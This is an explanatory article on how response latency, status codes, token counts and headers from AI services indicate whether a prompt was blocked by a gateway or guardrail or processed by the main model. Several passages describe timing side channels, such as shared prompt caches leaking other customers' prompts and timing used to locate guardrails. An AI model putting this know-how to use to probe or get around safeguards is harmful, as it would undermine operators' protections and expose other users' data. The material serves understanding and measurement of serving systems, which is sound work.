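# What response time reveals about whether an input reached the language model, and about the system behind an AI service

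## What happens between sending a prompt and receiving the first word

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a short word or a piece of a longer one. Most people use these models through an online service, where an app sends a prompt to a company's servers and the reply comes back, usually a few words at a time. The model takes a noticeable time to read the prompt and write the reply, and anyone who sends a request can measure this delay, called latency. Users cannot look inside a commercial service, so latency is one of the few things they can observe about how it works.

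A malformed request returns an error almost at once, whereas a request that the service accepts leaves the user waiting for a first word. The quick error suggests that the rejected request never reached the model, but whether that is true depends on what lies between the user and the model and on what counts as reaching it.

*Performance Benchmarking Profiles for Large Language Model Serving Systems* (Gaikwad, 2026) describes a typical arrangement. A gateway receives the request and checks who sent it. A guardrail, which Gaikwad calls an AI firewall, then inspects the prompt. The model engine, meaning the software and chips that run the model, produces the reply, which goes back out through a guardrail and the gateway. The document is one independent researcher's draft, posted with the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the internet's technical standards. It is not a standard,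 and its delay figures are illustrations, not measurements, but its layers broadly match what the large providers document about their own services.

### From the network to the queue

A request first crosses the public internet, where it can fail before reaching the provider. Some providers also put another company's network in front of their own. *Claude API errors*, Anthropic's list of the error codes its programming interface (API) returns, includes an example. If a customer sends more than 128 megabytes to the main message endpoint, Cloudflare, a firm that relays web traffic, returns an error before the request reaches Anthropic's API servers.

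Gateway software sets up the encrypted connection and checks the sender's credentials and the request's format. It also enforces rate limits, which cap how much a customer may send in a given period. Any of these checks can end the request. Anthropic returns code 401 for a bad key, 400 for a problem with the format or content, and 429 for a customer over the limit. None of this needs a language model, and Gaikwad treats the encryption, credential and format checks as a fixed overhead per request.

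A gateway can also answer a request itself, without passing it to the model. Some gateways keep a semantic cache, a store of old replies, and return one when a new question is close enough in meaning to an earlier one. In Gaikwad's example, two people ask for the capital of France in different words. The second person quickly receives a fluent answer from the cache.

Some limits apply to tokens instead of requests. OpenAI, for example, reports a customer's token limit and remaining tokens in headers, which are lines of technical information attached to a response. To apply such a limit in advance, a service has to count or estimate the tokens in the prompt, which it can do without running the model. It can also use the count to reject a prompt that exceeds the context window, the most text the model can handle at once. But the window has to hold both the prompt and the reply, so a request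 can pass this check and still run out of room during the reply. Anthropic has a separate label for replies cut off this way, after the model has read the prompt and written part of the answer.

Next, a guardrail checks the prompt. On Amazon's Bedrock service, AWS, the company's cloud division, checks the prompt against all of the customer's policies in parallel. If the prompt breaks one, the user receives a preset message and the main model's work "is discarded", which doesn't make clear whether that work had already started. Microsoft runs prompts and replies on its Azure OpenAI service through classification models and returns an API error when they classify a prompt as inappropriate. These checks add varying amounts of time. In Gaikwad's illustration, a guardrail takes 8 milliseconds to pass a clean prompt, 3 to block one that matches a known pattern, and 67 to block one whose meaning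 it has to analyze.

Guardrails that analyze a prompt's meaning use machine learning, and some are themselves language models. A prompt blocked by one of these has gone through a language model, but not the one the user was addressing. So "the model" has to mean the main model, the one that writes the reply.

A service that offers several models, or many copies of one, must then choose where to send the request. The choice can depend on fixed rules, cost, capability or current load. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes an optional setting that sends a request to a second model if a safety classifier declines it. If the classifier declines before any output, the wait for the first data includes the failed attempt. For about an hour afterwards, later requests in the same conversation can go straight to the second model, without running the requested one. A request can also fail before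 any model processes it because the service lacks capacity; Anthropic's API returns error code 529 when it is overloaded.

The rest of the delay is time spent in a queue. Engines process requests in batches, and a new request waits until there is room for it. This wait is close to zero on a quiet system but can be the largest part of the delay on a busy one. A short prompt that arrives behind a very long one may have to wait while the long one is processed. If the wait exceeds a time limit set by any system handling the request, the request times out, which Anthropic usually reports with code 504.

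### Prefill and decode

In this sequence, the main model starts only after the request leaves the queue, and it works in two stages. In the first, called prefill, it processes the whole prompt and produces the first token of the reply. For each prompt token, every layer of the model computes two lists of numbers, called keys and values, which the model uses to relate later tokens to earlier ones. The chips can process many prompt tokens at once, but each token adds arithmetic, which limits the speed of this stage. *Benchmarking Terminology for Large Language Model Serving* (Gaikwad, 2026), a companion draft, therefore describes prefill time as roughly proportional to the number of prompt tokens. For very long prompts, the time tends to grow faster than that, because in the standard design the model compares each token with every token before it.

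During decode, the model produces the remaining tokens one at a time. It needs each token before it can start on the next, so it mostly can't process them in parallel, as it does in prefill. At each step, the chips must also read the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, from memory, and this limits speed more than the arithmetic does. After the first token, a 300-token reply takes 299 steps and a 600-token reply takes 599, so decode time grows with the length of the reply.

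Prefill time therefore depends mainly on the length of the prompt, and decode time on the length of the reply. A fifty-page contract with a yes-or-no question requires a long prefill and hardly any decode. A one-line request for a long story requires a short prefill and a long decode, so the first word comes quickly and the last one much later. A timeout or a fault can cut either stage short, and decode also stops when the reply reaches its length limit.

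Services can shorten prefill with a prompt cache. Many prompts open with the same text, such as a company's standing instructions, a long document or the conversation so far. The cache stores the keys and values for an opening that the service has recently processed, so the next request with the same opening can skip that part of the work. As Yan and Zhang (2026) explain in *Mirage*, the match has to run unbroken from the first token because each token's keys and values depend on all the tokens before it. Changing one word near the top of a prompt therefore makes the stored results after that word useless. A request that can reuse stored results is a cache hit, and one that cannot is a cache miss.

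Prompt caches and semantic caches both make replies faster, but with a prompt cache the main model still runs. It reads the part of the prompt that the cache does not cover and writes a new reply. The cache shortens only the wait for the first token, by as much as 73% according to a figure that Yan and Zhang cite.

A user who times responses can notice a saving of that size. This makes the prompt cache a timing side channel, meaning that it leaks information through how long the system takes to respond. If a service shares one cache among its customers, a fast first token may show one customer that somebody else recently sent a prompt with the same opening. Gaikwad lists other timing side channels. Queue length depends on how many other people are using the service, the gaps between tokens shift as other requests join or leave the batch, and the time a guardrail takes can depend on its result.

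### The way back

A reply may have to pass a second guardrail. If that guardrail holds text back until it has checked it, the first word reaches the user late even if the model produced it promptly. In Gaikwad's example, an engine produces its first token after 200 milliseconds and a guardrail spends another 50 on inspection, so the user waits 250 milliseconds plus network time. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* (2026) describes holding text back as the default on Bedrock, where the guardrail collects and checks one or more chunks of the reply before sending them on. A guardrail can instead inspect the text as it streams, which doesn't delay the first word but causes small, irregular pauses between later words.

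A block at this stage looks different from a block on the prompt. On Azure, the user receives a response marked to show that the filter removed some of the text. On Anthropic's API, a classifier can stop a reply after part of it has been sent. Ordinary errors can also occur this late, and Anthropic warns that one may follow even after a streamed response has returned HTTP status 200, the code for success.

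### What the delay adds up to

Two quantities describe the wait as a user experiences it. Time to first token runs from sending the request to receiving the first piece of generated text. Inter-token latency is the gap between one piece and the next. For a reply of $N$ tokens, Yan and Zhang write the total as

$$\text{total time} = \text{time to first token} + \sum_{i=2}^{N} \text{inter-token latency}_i$$

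The sum starts at the second token because the first term already covers the first one. That first term breaks down along the path of the request:

$$\text{time to first token} = \text{network} + \text{gateway} + \text{checks} + \text{queue} + \text{prefill}$$

Here "checks" includes any inspection of the reply that holds up its first word, and "network" covers the trip in both directions.

In one of Gaikwad's illustrations, the gateway adds 15 milliseconds, the check on the prompt 45, the engine's queue and prefill together 180, and the check on the reply 12. Excluding network time, the first token arrives after 252 milliseconds. If the reply is 200 tokens long and each token after the first takes 50 milliseconds, decode adds 199 × 50 milliseconds, or just under 10 seconds, and the whole reply takes about 10.2 seconds. The stages before the engine account for 60 milliseconds of that total.

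The sum is only approximate because the parts affect one another. For instance, a slow guardrail can cause a backlog at the gateway. The second formula also needs an extra term for models that reason before they answer. These models decode their thinking tokens before the answer, so the wait for the answer's first word includes some decode as well as prefill, and it can be long even when the prompt is short and the servers are idle. On several current Claude models, customers cannot turn thinking off, though they can have Anthropic omit the thinking text from the response.

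Both formulas also assume that the service streams its reply. If it sends the whole text at once, time to first token equals total time, and the length of the reply may affect that time far more than any other factor.

### The user's clock and the server's

A request's measured latency depends on where it is measured. A client, meaning the user's own program, measures the time from sending the request to receiving the first text, which covers every term in the second formula. AWS Labs treats the first non-empty token as the first text, because some systems send a blank one before it. An operator can also measure inside the service, where a clock at the engine records only the queue and prefill. In Gaikwad's illustration, the client would record 252 milliseconds plus the network time, and the engine 180 milliseconds, for the same token.

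Some services report their own time measurements to the customer. OpenAI's responses carry a header, openai-processing-ms, with the time the company spent processing the request. LiteLLM, a gateway program that customers can place in front of other companies' models, reports its own share separately. The example values in LiteLLM's *Response Headers* are 15.1 milliseconds for the gateway and 256 for the provider. A client can use these figures to estimate how much of the wait was due to the network, which it could not do by timing the response alone. However, the customer has to trust the operator's number, and a single processing time does not show how much of it went to the guardrail, the queue or the model.

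A client can reliably time an interval with its own clock, but it cannot simply compare that clock with the server's to measure how long data takes to travel in one direction. Readings from two machines are comparable only if their clocks are synchronized, and the error can easily exceed the few milliseconds that a gateway check takes.

The network can also change the gaps between tokens. Several tokens may travel in one packet, so the client sees them arrive together, followed by a longer pause, even though the model produced them at an even pace. For this reason, Gaikwad uses "inter-token latency" only for gaps measured at the server and "time between tokens" for the gaps a client sees.

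### Admitted, processed, answered

"Reached the model" can mean at least three things, and a single request can satisfy one of them without the next.

A service has *admitted* a request once it passes the request to the main model's queue. If a prompt clears every check but times out in the queue before prefill begins, the service has admitted it even though the main model never computed anything on it.

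The main model has *processed* a request once it has computed on it, whatever happens to the result. Gaikwad describes a service whose gateway times out after 10 seconds while its engine allows 30. The engine finishes a reply at 12 seconds, but the user has already received an error, and the system discards the reply. The request appears to the user to have failed, even though the model processed the whole prompt and generated a complete answer.

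The main model has *answered* a request if it wrote the reply that the user saw. A refusal written by the main model counts as an answer, because the request still reached the model.

The three senses are easiest to confuse when a request is refused. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* distinguishes a model refusal, which arrives as ordinary text; an input that fails validation, which produces a 400 error; and a classifier block, which arrives as a successful response with "refusal" as the reason for stopping. An app may show the same apology for all three, so the user can't tell from it whether the main model answered or the service never admitted the request. A classifier block can come after the model has written part of a reply, which shows that the model processed the prompt. It can also come before any output, which leaves open whether the model processed the prompt.

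## The case that response time shows where a request stopped

A format check, a guardrail and the main model may produce similarly worded apologies, but they differ greatly in speed. A format check compares the request with a set of rules, while a large model does billions of calculations for every token. The case for timing rests on this difference, because a reply that arrives sooner than the main model could have written it must have come from something else.

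### The fastest reply a model can give

Format checks are ordinary software, and a popular service may run them thousands of times a second. *Blaze* (Viotti, 2025) processes the rules for one common kind of check ahead of time, which makes it about ten times faster on average than existing tools. The rest of a gateway's work is quick too. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) describes a secured relay between customers and model providers that added a median of 5.7 milliseconds to a small request. Heavier traffic doesn't necessarily add much delay. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) reports a load test on four copies of a gateway, in which going from 1,000 to 2,000 simulated users changed the gateway's delay by at most a millisecond.

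A guardrail takes longer, especially if it is itself a language model. The one in *Persona Guardrail* (2026) uses a few billion weights at a time and produces a single token that means either allow or block. Its median check time was 19 to 25 milliseconds, and 90% of its checks finished within about 61 milliseconds.

Large models are much slower than this. In *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (2026), the median wait for the first data was about 1.3 seconds across 30 streamed requests to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Small models can be quicker. In *Comparison of Models*, an undated page from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, the lowest time to a first answer token is 0.20 seconds, for Tiny Aya Global, and the next lowest is 0.40 seconds.

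These are typical waits, and the argument needs a minimum. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, works one out from the hardware. To produce a token, a chip has to read all the model's weights once and do about two arithmetic operations per weight for every request in the batch. It can do both jobs at the same time, so the slower one sets the pace:

$$\text{time per token} = \max\left(\frac{wP}{M},\ \frac{2Pb}{F}\right)$$

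Here $P$ is the number of weights, $w$ the bytes per weight, $M$ the bytes the chip can read per second, $b$ the number of requests in the batch and $F$ the operations the chip can do per second. By Erdil's figures, an Nvidia H100 chip takes about 24 milliseconds to read its full 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with 70 billion weights of two bytes each occupies 140 gigabytes, so one chip would take about 42 milliseconds per token if the model fitted in its memory.

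Operators split large models across many chips, which shortens the time spent reading the model's weights, but the chips then spend time exchanging partial results. Beyond a certain number, adding chips makes the model slower. For Llama 3 70B, an open model of this size, Erdil estimates a maximum speed of 234 tokens per second, on 26 chips. The estimated maximum is 966 tokens per second for the much smaller Llama 3 8B and 56 for GPT-4, based on an outside report of GPT-4's design.

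At 234 tokens per second, one token takes about 4 milliseconds, which is less than many network trips, so a single quick token can't rule out that the model produced it. The timing of a whole message is much more informative. An apology of 60 tokens would take Llama 3 70B at least 256 milliseconds and GPT-4 more than a second, but Llama 3 8B only 62 milliseconds. If all 60 tokens arrive within 100 milliseconds, neither of the larger models wrote them one by one on this hardware, though the smallest could have. The argument therefore requires some idea of the model's size.

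It also needs a margin because Erdil's limits are for short prompts on H100 chips, and newer or specialized chips can be faster. Some services also use speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them together. Carlini and Nasr (2024) report in *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference* that this can double a large model's speed. Llama 3 70B would then take 128 milliseconds to produce the apology, still slightly too slow for the example.

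When the argument works, it shows only that the main model did not answer the prompt. The model may still have processed some of it, because a service that checks a prompt while the model is already processing it could reject the prompt just as fast.

### The precedent in web security

Security researchers drew conclusions like this from response times long before chatbots. In *Exposing Private Information by Timing Web Applications* (2007), Bortz, Boneh and Nandy looked at login pages that gave the same error message whether or not a username existed. The sites often ran different code for valid and invalid usernames, which took different amounts of time. For two popular sites, they estimated that the quickest of ten attempts would identify valid accounts more than 95% of the time.

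Response times can also reveal how many items a site is storing. A photo-sharing program called Gallery went through every album, including the hidden ones, before it displayed the public ones, so its response time rose roughly linearly with the total number of albums. On a fast, short network path, the quickest of 20 responses was enough to tell exactly how many albums a gallery had when only one was visible. In another attack, a malicious page in the victim's own browser could time a retailer's shopping-cart page and estimate the number of items in the cart to within 10%, using ten timings of that page and ten of a reference page.

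The reference page corrected for the speed of the victim's connection. Bortz and colleagues suggest using a nonexistent page on the same site, because the error it returns usually does not depend on the hidden data. Someone timing an AI service can similarly send a deliberately malformed request that the provider's documentation says will be rejected. The response time shows how long the network and the first checks take, and the tester can compare it with the response time of an unexplained reply.

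Language models should make timing differences easier to detect. Traditional timing attacks often have to detect differences of about a microsecond, for example to tell whether a processor already had some data in its fastest memory. Carlini and Nasr point out that a language model often takes a fraction of a second on a single token, so differences in its work change the response time enough to measure across a network. They used these timing differences to learn about encrypted conversations with commercial chatbots.

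The noise is also larger. In the tests of the secured relay, the wait for a first token varied by hundreds of milliseconds between requests. But noise of this kind only adds time, which is why Bortz and colleagues kept the quickest response and discarded the rest. A fast reply is therefore better evidence of a rejection than a slow reply is of an answer, because a congested network can make a rejection as slow as a model's answer but can't deliver an answer before the model has produced it.

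### What one fast reply is worth

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a service rejects half of the requests somebody sends and the main model answers the other half. The service returns 95% of the rejections within 150 milliseconds, compared with 1% of the model's answers.

Out of 1,000 requests, 500 are rejections, and 475 of these come back fast. The other 500 are answers, of which 5 come back fast. So 475 of the 480 fast replies are rejections:

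$$P(\text{rejected} \mid \text{fast}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.95}{0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.01} \approx 0.99$$

The remaining 520 replies are slow, and 25 of them are rejections, so a slow reply has about a 5% chance of being a rejection.

Now suppose the service is busy and only 60% of rejections return within 150 milliseconds, while the model is no faster than before. A fast reply is still a rejection about 98% of the time. But the chance that a slow reply is a rejection rises from 5% to about 29%.

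For a fast reply, the result depends most on the 1% of requests that the model answers within 150 milliseconds. If the model were small enough to answer 20% that quickly, the 99% would fall to 83%. The starting odds matter too. If the service rejected only one request in a hundred, a fast reply would be about as likely to be an answer as a rejection, even with the original 95% and 1%. The calculation also allows for only two kinds of reply, so it leaves out fast answers from a semantic cache.

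An outsider can estimate some of these numbers from requests whose outcome is known, but rarely all of them. They can also change one thing about the request and see whether the response time changes with it. This method is closer to how Bortz and colleagues counted albums, and it doesn't depend on choosing the right threshold.

### Does the time grow with the prompt?

If the main model reads the prompt, a longer prompt should mean a longer wait for the first token. If a gateway rejects the request because of a bad key, the length of the prompt should hardly matter. *A Task Decomposition and Planning Framework for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) gives an approximate formula for prefill, which for a single request is

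$$\text{prefill time} \approx \frac{2sP}{F}$$

where $s$ is the number of prompt tokens and the other letters mean the same as before.

Bendi-Ouis and Hinaut (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Scientific Paper Search*, ran open models on their own hardware, with no commercial gateway in front of them. They used prompts of 512 to about 131,000 tokens and limited each reply to 100 tokens. On both of their systems, the wait for the first token rose with prompt length. With the longest prompts, it made up 93% to 99% of the total response time.

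The research group Epoch AI ran a similar test on commercial GPT and Claude models. It turned reasoning off and asked for a one-word reply, so that almost nothing but the prompt varied. It put a unique number near the start of each prompt to keep the prompt cache from covering the text after it. It also shuffled the order of long and short prompts so that a period of heavy traffic would not affect only one length. For GPT-6 Sol, the fitted time to first token was 1.32 seconds at about 50,000 tokens and 17.43 seconds at about 850,000.

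No format check would plausibly take 17 seconds, but the prompts that produced a difference that large were enormous. Extending a 100,000-token prompt by 10,000 tokens added between 0.07 and 0.22 seconds, depending on the model. An extra paragraph would add far less than the ordinary variation between requests. OpenAI's *Latency optimization* similarly estimates that, in everyday use, halving a prompt may save only 1–5% of the total time. According to *LAPS* (2026), memory access can also limit the speed of a short prefill, so the growth that the formula predicts may appear only beyond a certain length.

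A long prompt also takes longer to upload and to split into tokens. *Taking Tokenization off the Host for Agentic LLM Serving* (2026) reports that prefill normally hides the time spent splitting, but not when most of a long prompt is in the cache. A guardrail that is a language model also has its own prefill. So a response time that rises with prompt length shows that something read the prompt, but not that the main model did.

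The rate at which response time grows with input length helps to distinguish a guardrail from the main model. By the formula, each extra token adds time in proportion to the number of weights in use. On the same hardware, a guardrail using 3 billion weights should therefore slow down only a tenth as much per token as a main model using 30 billion. A tester can measure the growth for ordinary questions, which the main model answers, and compare it with the growth for the request in doubt. If response time grows at the same rate for both, the main model probably read both.

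The shape of the growth in response time is a weaker clue. Epoch AI found that for GPT-5.6, each extra token added more time as the prompt got longer, as one would expect from a model that compares every token with all earlier ones. Uploading a prompt should not produce that curve, but a guardrail of the same design could. The lack of a curve doesn't rule out a large model either, since the time for Claude Sonnet 5 rose in almost a straight line.

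A response time that stays flat as the input grows is harder to interpret than one that rises. The prompt cache may have covered most of the added text. Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) collected coding-agent logs from 43 developers for *TraceLab*, and about 96% of the input in those logs came from a cache. For OpenAI's Codex, the estimated wait for the first token rose only from about 1.5 to 2.9 seconds as the input grew from 12,000 to 185,000 tokens, and it varied widely at any length. An intermediary may also have shortened the prompt. According to *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (2026), some gateways silently discard part of a long conversation before passing it on.

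Response time can even fall as prompts get longer. The service described in *Persona Guardrail* rejects prompts above a length limit, about 2% of its traffic, before it schedules any work on its AI chips, so its longest prompts may get some of its fastest replies. A sudden drop in response time at a particular length is good evidence that a length check stopped the requests above that length.

### Does the time grow with the reply?

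The second test changes how much text the user asks for. If the gap between tokens were 20 milliseconds, for example, a reply with 450 more tokens would take 9 seconds longer. A preset rejection takes the same time whether the user asks for a sentence or an essay.

The effect of output length is much easier to detect than the effect of prompt length. OpenAI's rule of thumb is that halving the output may halve the total time. *Viability and Performance of a Private LLM Server for SMBs* (2025), a benchmark of one open model on consumer hardware, also found that a request's total time depended mostly on the number of tokens generated.

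The test can also rule out an important alternative explanation, that the request stopped at a guardrail. A guardrail that checks the prompt and produces a one-token verdict does the same amount of work however long a reply the user wants. If the total time rises steadily with the length of the reply, and the text streams out at an even pace, a language model is very probably writing it. That model may not be the one the user asked for, since some services send requests to a second model.

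The tester should ask for a longer reply in the prompt and not change the maximum length setting. According to Microsoft's *Performance and latency*, a higher maximum makes a request slower even when the model generates a similar number of tokens, because the service initially reserves computing time for the full amount. Someone who raised the maximum could mistake this delay for the time it takes to write more text.

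A guardrail that checks the output can also add to response time as replies get longer, because it has more text to inspect. In a paper for the 2024 NDSS security conference, Deng and colleagues inferred from response times that two chatbots checked generated text but not prompts.

The reply-length test is least useful for refusals. A model may decline to write an essay in the same two sentences it uses to decline a paragraph, so the total time stays flat even though the model answered both times. The total also stays flat when developers store refusals as fixed text, which OpenAI suggests as a way to save time. For a short refusal, the prompt-length test is more informative, because the main model has to read the whole prompt before it can decline.

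## The case that response time is only supporting evidence

Several different sequences of events can produce the same delay. Suppose an apology arrives after two seconds. The request may have waited 1.5 seconds in a queue before the main model read it and declined. A guardrail may have checked the prompt for nearly two seconds and then blocked it. Or the user's software may have failed to connect, waited, tried again and received an instant rejection. The main model answered in the first case but may never have received the request in the other two.

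Someone who holds this view can accept that if a long message arrives faster than a large model could write it, something else must have written it. But most replies arrive slowly enough that the main model could have written them, and when a reply arrives too fast for that, its speed doesn't identify what did write it. So response time can strengthen a conclusion that other evidence already supports, but it is rarely enough by itself.

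The earlier worked example, in which 99% of fast replies were rejections, included only two kinds of reply. Suppose the service still rejects 500 of 1,000 requests and returns 95% of those rejections within 150 milliseconds. Of the other 500 requests, the gateway answers 100 from a semantic cache, all within that time. A router sends another 100 to a small model, which answers 20 of them that quickly. The main model answers the last 300, and 3 of its replies are fast. Rejections then make up 475 of the 598 fast replies, or 79%. If the service rejected only 100 requests and the main model answered the extra 400, the share would drop to 43%.

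Someone who reads the replies can do better than these percentages, because a correct answer about the capital of France does not look like a rejection. But most of the evidence then comes from the wording, and response time adds little.

The table lists causes of fast and slow replies other than an early rejection or a long prompt.

| Cause | What the user notices | Did the request reach the main model? |
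|---|---|---|
| The gateway returns a stored answer | A fast, fluent reply | No. The model wrote the text for an earlier request |
| A smaller model answers instead | A fast, fluent reply | Usually not. Another model answered |
| The main model declines briefly | A normal wait for the first word, then an early finish | Yes, and it answered |
| A long queue | A slow first word, or a timeout | Admitted, but processed only if its turn came |
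| Failed attempts and retries | A slow reply, or a late error | It depends on where each attempt failed |
| A slow guardrail on the prompt | A slow first word, or a slow block | Only if the guardrail passed the prompt or ran alongside the model |
| Hidden reasoning | A slow first word | Processed, and usually answered |
| A guardrail holds back the reply | A long silence, then a lot of text at once | Processed, but answered only if the guardrail released the text |

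### Other causes of a fast reply

A stored answer doesn't fit neatly into the three senses of reaching the model. The main model wrote the words the user sees, but it wrote them for someone else's request and never processed this one. A semantic cache could also store a refusal. The next person to ask something similar would then receive the model's own refusal as quickly as a gateway rejection, and neither the wording nor the delay would show where it came from.

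A smaller model can also produce a fast reply, and the user may not know that the service chose one. Microsoft (2025) describes a model router for cloud customers, who address every request to "model-router" and let the router select the underlying model. This undermines the argument from a model's maximum speed, because a reply that seems impossibly fast for the largest model available may be normal for the model that wrote it.

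Response time is hardest to interpret when the main model itself gives a short refusal. Suppose the first token takes 600 milliseconds and each later token takes 20. A 400-token answer then takes about 8.6 seconds and a 20-token refusal just under one second, even though the model read the whole prompt both times. A user who watches the text stream in can see that the refusal's first word took as long as usual. But if the user times only the finished reply, the refusal is almost nine times faster than the answer, much as it would be if a guardrail had blocked the prompt. Mindgard (2026), a security company involved in the research for *Behind the Refusal* (Hackett and Garraghan, 2026), reports that status codes and wording were more reliable than timing in the paper's tests. It says timing raised false alarms because unguarded models also gave shorter replies to malicious prompts.

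### Other causes of a slow reply

Some delays have little to do with the prompt or the reply. OpenAI lets customers submit requests to run in the background, with completion windows of two or eight hours. Such a request may wait in a queue for much longer than the model takes to process it.

The user's own software can add delay too. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, retries temporary failures up to 10 times before it shows an error, and it waits longer after each failure. If the first wait were one second and each later wait were double the one before, three failures would add seven seconds to a reply that the model then wrote at its normal speed. If every attempt failed, the error could be among the slowest responses the user receives, even if no attempt reached the model.

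Guardrails slow down under load. *Persona Guardrail* tested its guardrail on a single AI chip. At least 90% of checks finished within 100 milliseconds at every level of traffic, but at 30 requests per second the slowest 1% took longer. Microsoft tells its customers to expect roughly 50 to 100 milliseconds for each point where a guardrail intervenes, so a service that checks both the prompt and the reply might add 100 to 200 milliseconds. That is small compared with a wait of a second or more, but it is about as long as the fastest small models take to start answering.

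According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, the company may delay a streamed reply while it runs additional checks on a user who may be violating its policies. The text begins to stream only if the reply passes. Otherwise, the user receives no tokens after a long wait that looks like a sign that a model is working. The main model may have written a complete reply in that time, but the delay doesn't show whether it did.

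These extra checks also depend on the account's recent requests. OpenAI lists two triggers: the content of the current request or response, and a high volume of recent cybersecurity or biology requests that its systems classify as potentially risky. In the second case, the checks may temporarily run on every request the account sends to GPT-5.6 Sol, so a question about gardening could take longer from one account than from another. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* adds that a notice about such a check does not alone mean the company has found a violation.

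Running the experiment could distort the comparisons that the case for timing relies on. A researcher who sends a long run of legitimate security questions could change how the service treats the whole account, including the harmless requests used for comparison. Response times for the two groups would then differ less than they should, or the later half of the experiment would be slower than the earlier half.

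A slow guardrail doesn't always produce a slow reply, either. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, if Azure's filter is down or can't finish in time, the request completes without filtering. A user who measures only response time might mistake the unfiltered answer for one that had passed the filter.

Hidden reasoning can also make it look to the user as though the service is holding back a finished answer. A contributor to *Text streaming for 5.1+ models not working anymore*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, points out that recent models can think for a long time and then write quickly. The model has processed the prompt whether it is still reasoning or the service is holding back its finished answer, but in the second case a guardrail may still block the text.

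Services hold text back in several ways. F5, a network security company, sells a product that sits between customers and model providers. On its main routes, the product collects the whole reply, checks it and returns it in one piece, even if the customer asked for streaming. OpenAI's guardrail software also shows the user nothing by default until every guardrail has finished, according to *Streaming vs Blocking*, a part of the software's guide. The faster setting still runs the checks on the prompt first, but then streams the reply to the user immediately.

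NVIDIA's guardrail software has a comparable switch. With the switch on, the user receives tokens as the model writes them, while the guardrail collects the same tokens and checks them in groups of, for example, 200. If a service instead held back each group until it had checked it, and the model took 20 milliseconds per token, the user would wait about four more seconds for the first word. This setting would therefore change the time to first token even if the model and prompt stayed the same.

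Holding text back also weakens the prompt-length test. If a service returns each reply in one piece, a tester might mistake the time the model spent writing a long answer for time spent reading the prompt.

### Status codes and reasons for stopping

API customers receive a status code with each response. A code of 200 means success, codes in the 400s usually mean a problem with the request, and codes in the 500s mean a problem at the server. Many responses also include a short label for why the reply ended. Unlike a delay, these codes and labels are explicit statements by the operator, but their meaning varies between providers.

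Microsoft's Azure service returns a 400 error when its filter blocks a prompt, and a 200 with "content_filter" as the finish reason when it blocks a reply. The status code therefore distinguishes the two kinds of block, which response time can't do reliably. The status code doesn't make this distinction on Anthropic's API, which returns a 200 even when a classifier stops a request before any output. Anthropic warns customers that monitoring based only on error rates will miss these refusals.

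Google's *Safety and content filters* describes another arrangement for its Gemini models. A blocked prompt comes back with a "blockReason", and a blocked reply comes back with its text removed and a "finishReason" such as SAFETY. Google defines SAFETY to mean that a filter stopped token generation, so it is good evidence that the model processed the prompt. A blockReason shows that the model did not answer, but it doesn't show whether the model had begun to process the prompt when the filter rejected it.

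OpenAI likewise lists "content_filter" among the reasons a response may be incomplete, along with others such as reaching the maximum number of output tokens. For explaining a short reply, that field is more useful than many timings because it distinguishes a reply that a filter cut off from one that reached its length limit, and the two could easily take the same time.

The wording that accompanies these labels is less dependable. Anthropic's refusals can include a category, such as "cyber" or "bio", and an explanation, but Anthropic advises developers to display the explanation rather than parse it in software, because the text may change. Some refusals have no category at all. Google similarly has labels for "other" and for an unspecified reason. An error message can identify a layer only if the operator chose to name it.

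Even when a request returns status 200 and an ordinary answer, the operator may report something that response time can't show. For example, when Azure's filter fails to run, the response includes an error object saying so. Without that object, the customer would have no reason to suspect that the filter had not run.

### What token counts show

API responses usually include a count of the tokens in the prompt and in the reply. The input count does not prove that the model processed the prompt. OpenAI, for example, counts the input tokens of batch and background requests when the customer submits them, which may be hours before the model begins.

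Services can also report input tokens for requests they refuse. In one of Anthropic's examples, a classifier stops a request before any output, and the response still lists 412 input tokens and zero output tokens. In Google's example of a blocked prompt, the count is 7 tokens, the same as in its example of a prompt that passed. An input count therefore shows that the service received the text and split it into tokens, but it doesn't show even that the service admitted the request.

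Like response time, a charge on the bill doesn't prove that the main model answered, because Anthropic bills some refusals that come before any output. It charges for refusals labeled "bio", for example, but not for those labeled "cyber". The company says the charges are meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards, and that it bills only the categories in which it measures few mistaken refusals.

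Output token counts are much stronger evidence than response time. If a service reports that it generated tokens, some model processed the prompt, whether or not the user saw the result. A user's post on Google's developer forum, *Gemini 3.0/2.5 API returns HTTP 200 with empty content*, describes replies with a success code, a normal finish reason and no text. The usage data recorded around 1,500 output tokens, all for reasoning. If the count was right, the model had processed the prompt but had not answered. At 20 milliseconds per token, such an empty reply would take 30 seconds.

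The absence of output tokens proves less than their presence. Google's example of a blocked reply lists 38 prompt tokens and 38 tokens in total, leaving none for the reply, even though its label means that a filter stopped the model while it was generating. A zero may mean only that the service doesn't count discarded text.

Anthropic's fallback setting provides the clearest record. If a classifier stops the first model partway through a non-streaming reply, the response omits the unfinished text and contains only the second model's answer. The "iterations" list in the usage data still shows both attempts and the output tokens of each, so the customer can tell that the first model processed the prompt and the second one answered it. With only the response time, the customer would see a single longer wait and couldn't tell when the first attempt ended.

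The list also helps developers identify a switch between models when no attempt failed. When Anthropic sends later requests in the same conversation straight to the second model, the replies contain no handoff marker, because no model declined anything. Anthropic tells developers to check the list for an entry naming the second model and none for the model they requested. An outsider relying on timing would have to infer the switch from a change in speed, which lighter server traffic could also cause.

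### Headers and the order of events

Response headers can settle some of the questions that a delay leaves open. Future AGI's *Request & response headers* describes a gateway that reports which provider handled the request, how long it took, what it cost and whether the answer came from a cache. A customer can therefore check whether a fast reply was a stored one. LiteLLM has headers for retries, fallbacks and the delay it adds itself, so its customers can distinguish a slow model from a fast one that the gateway had to try several times.

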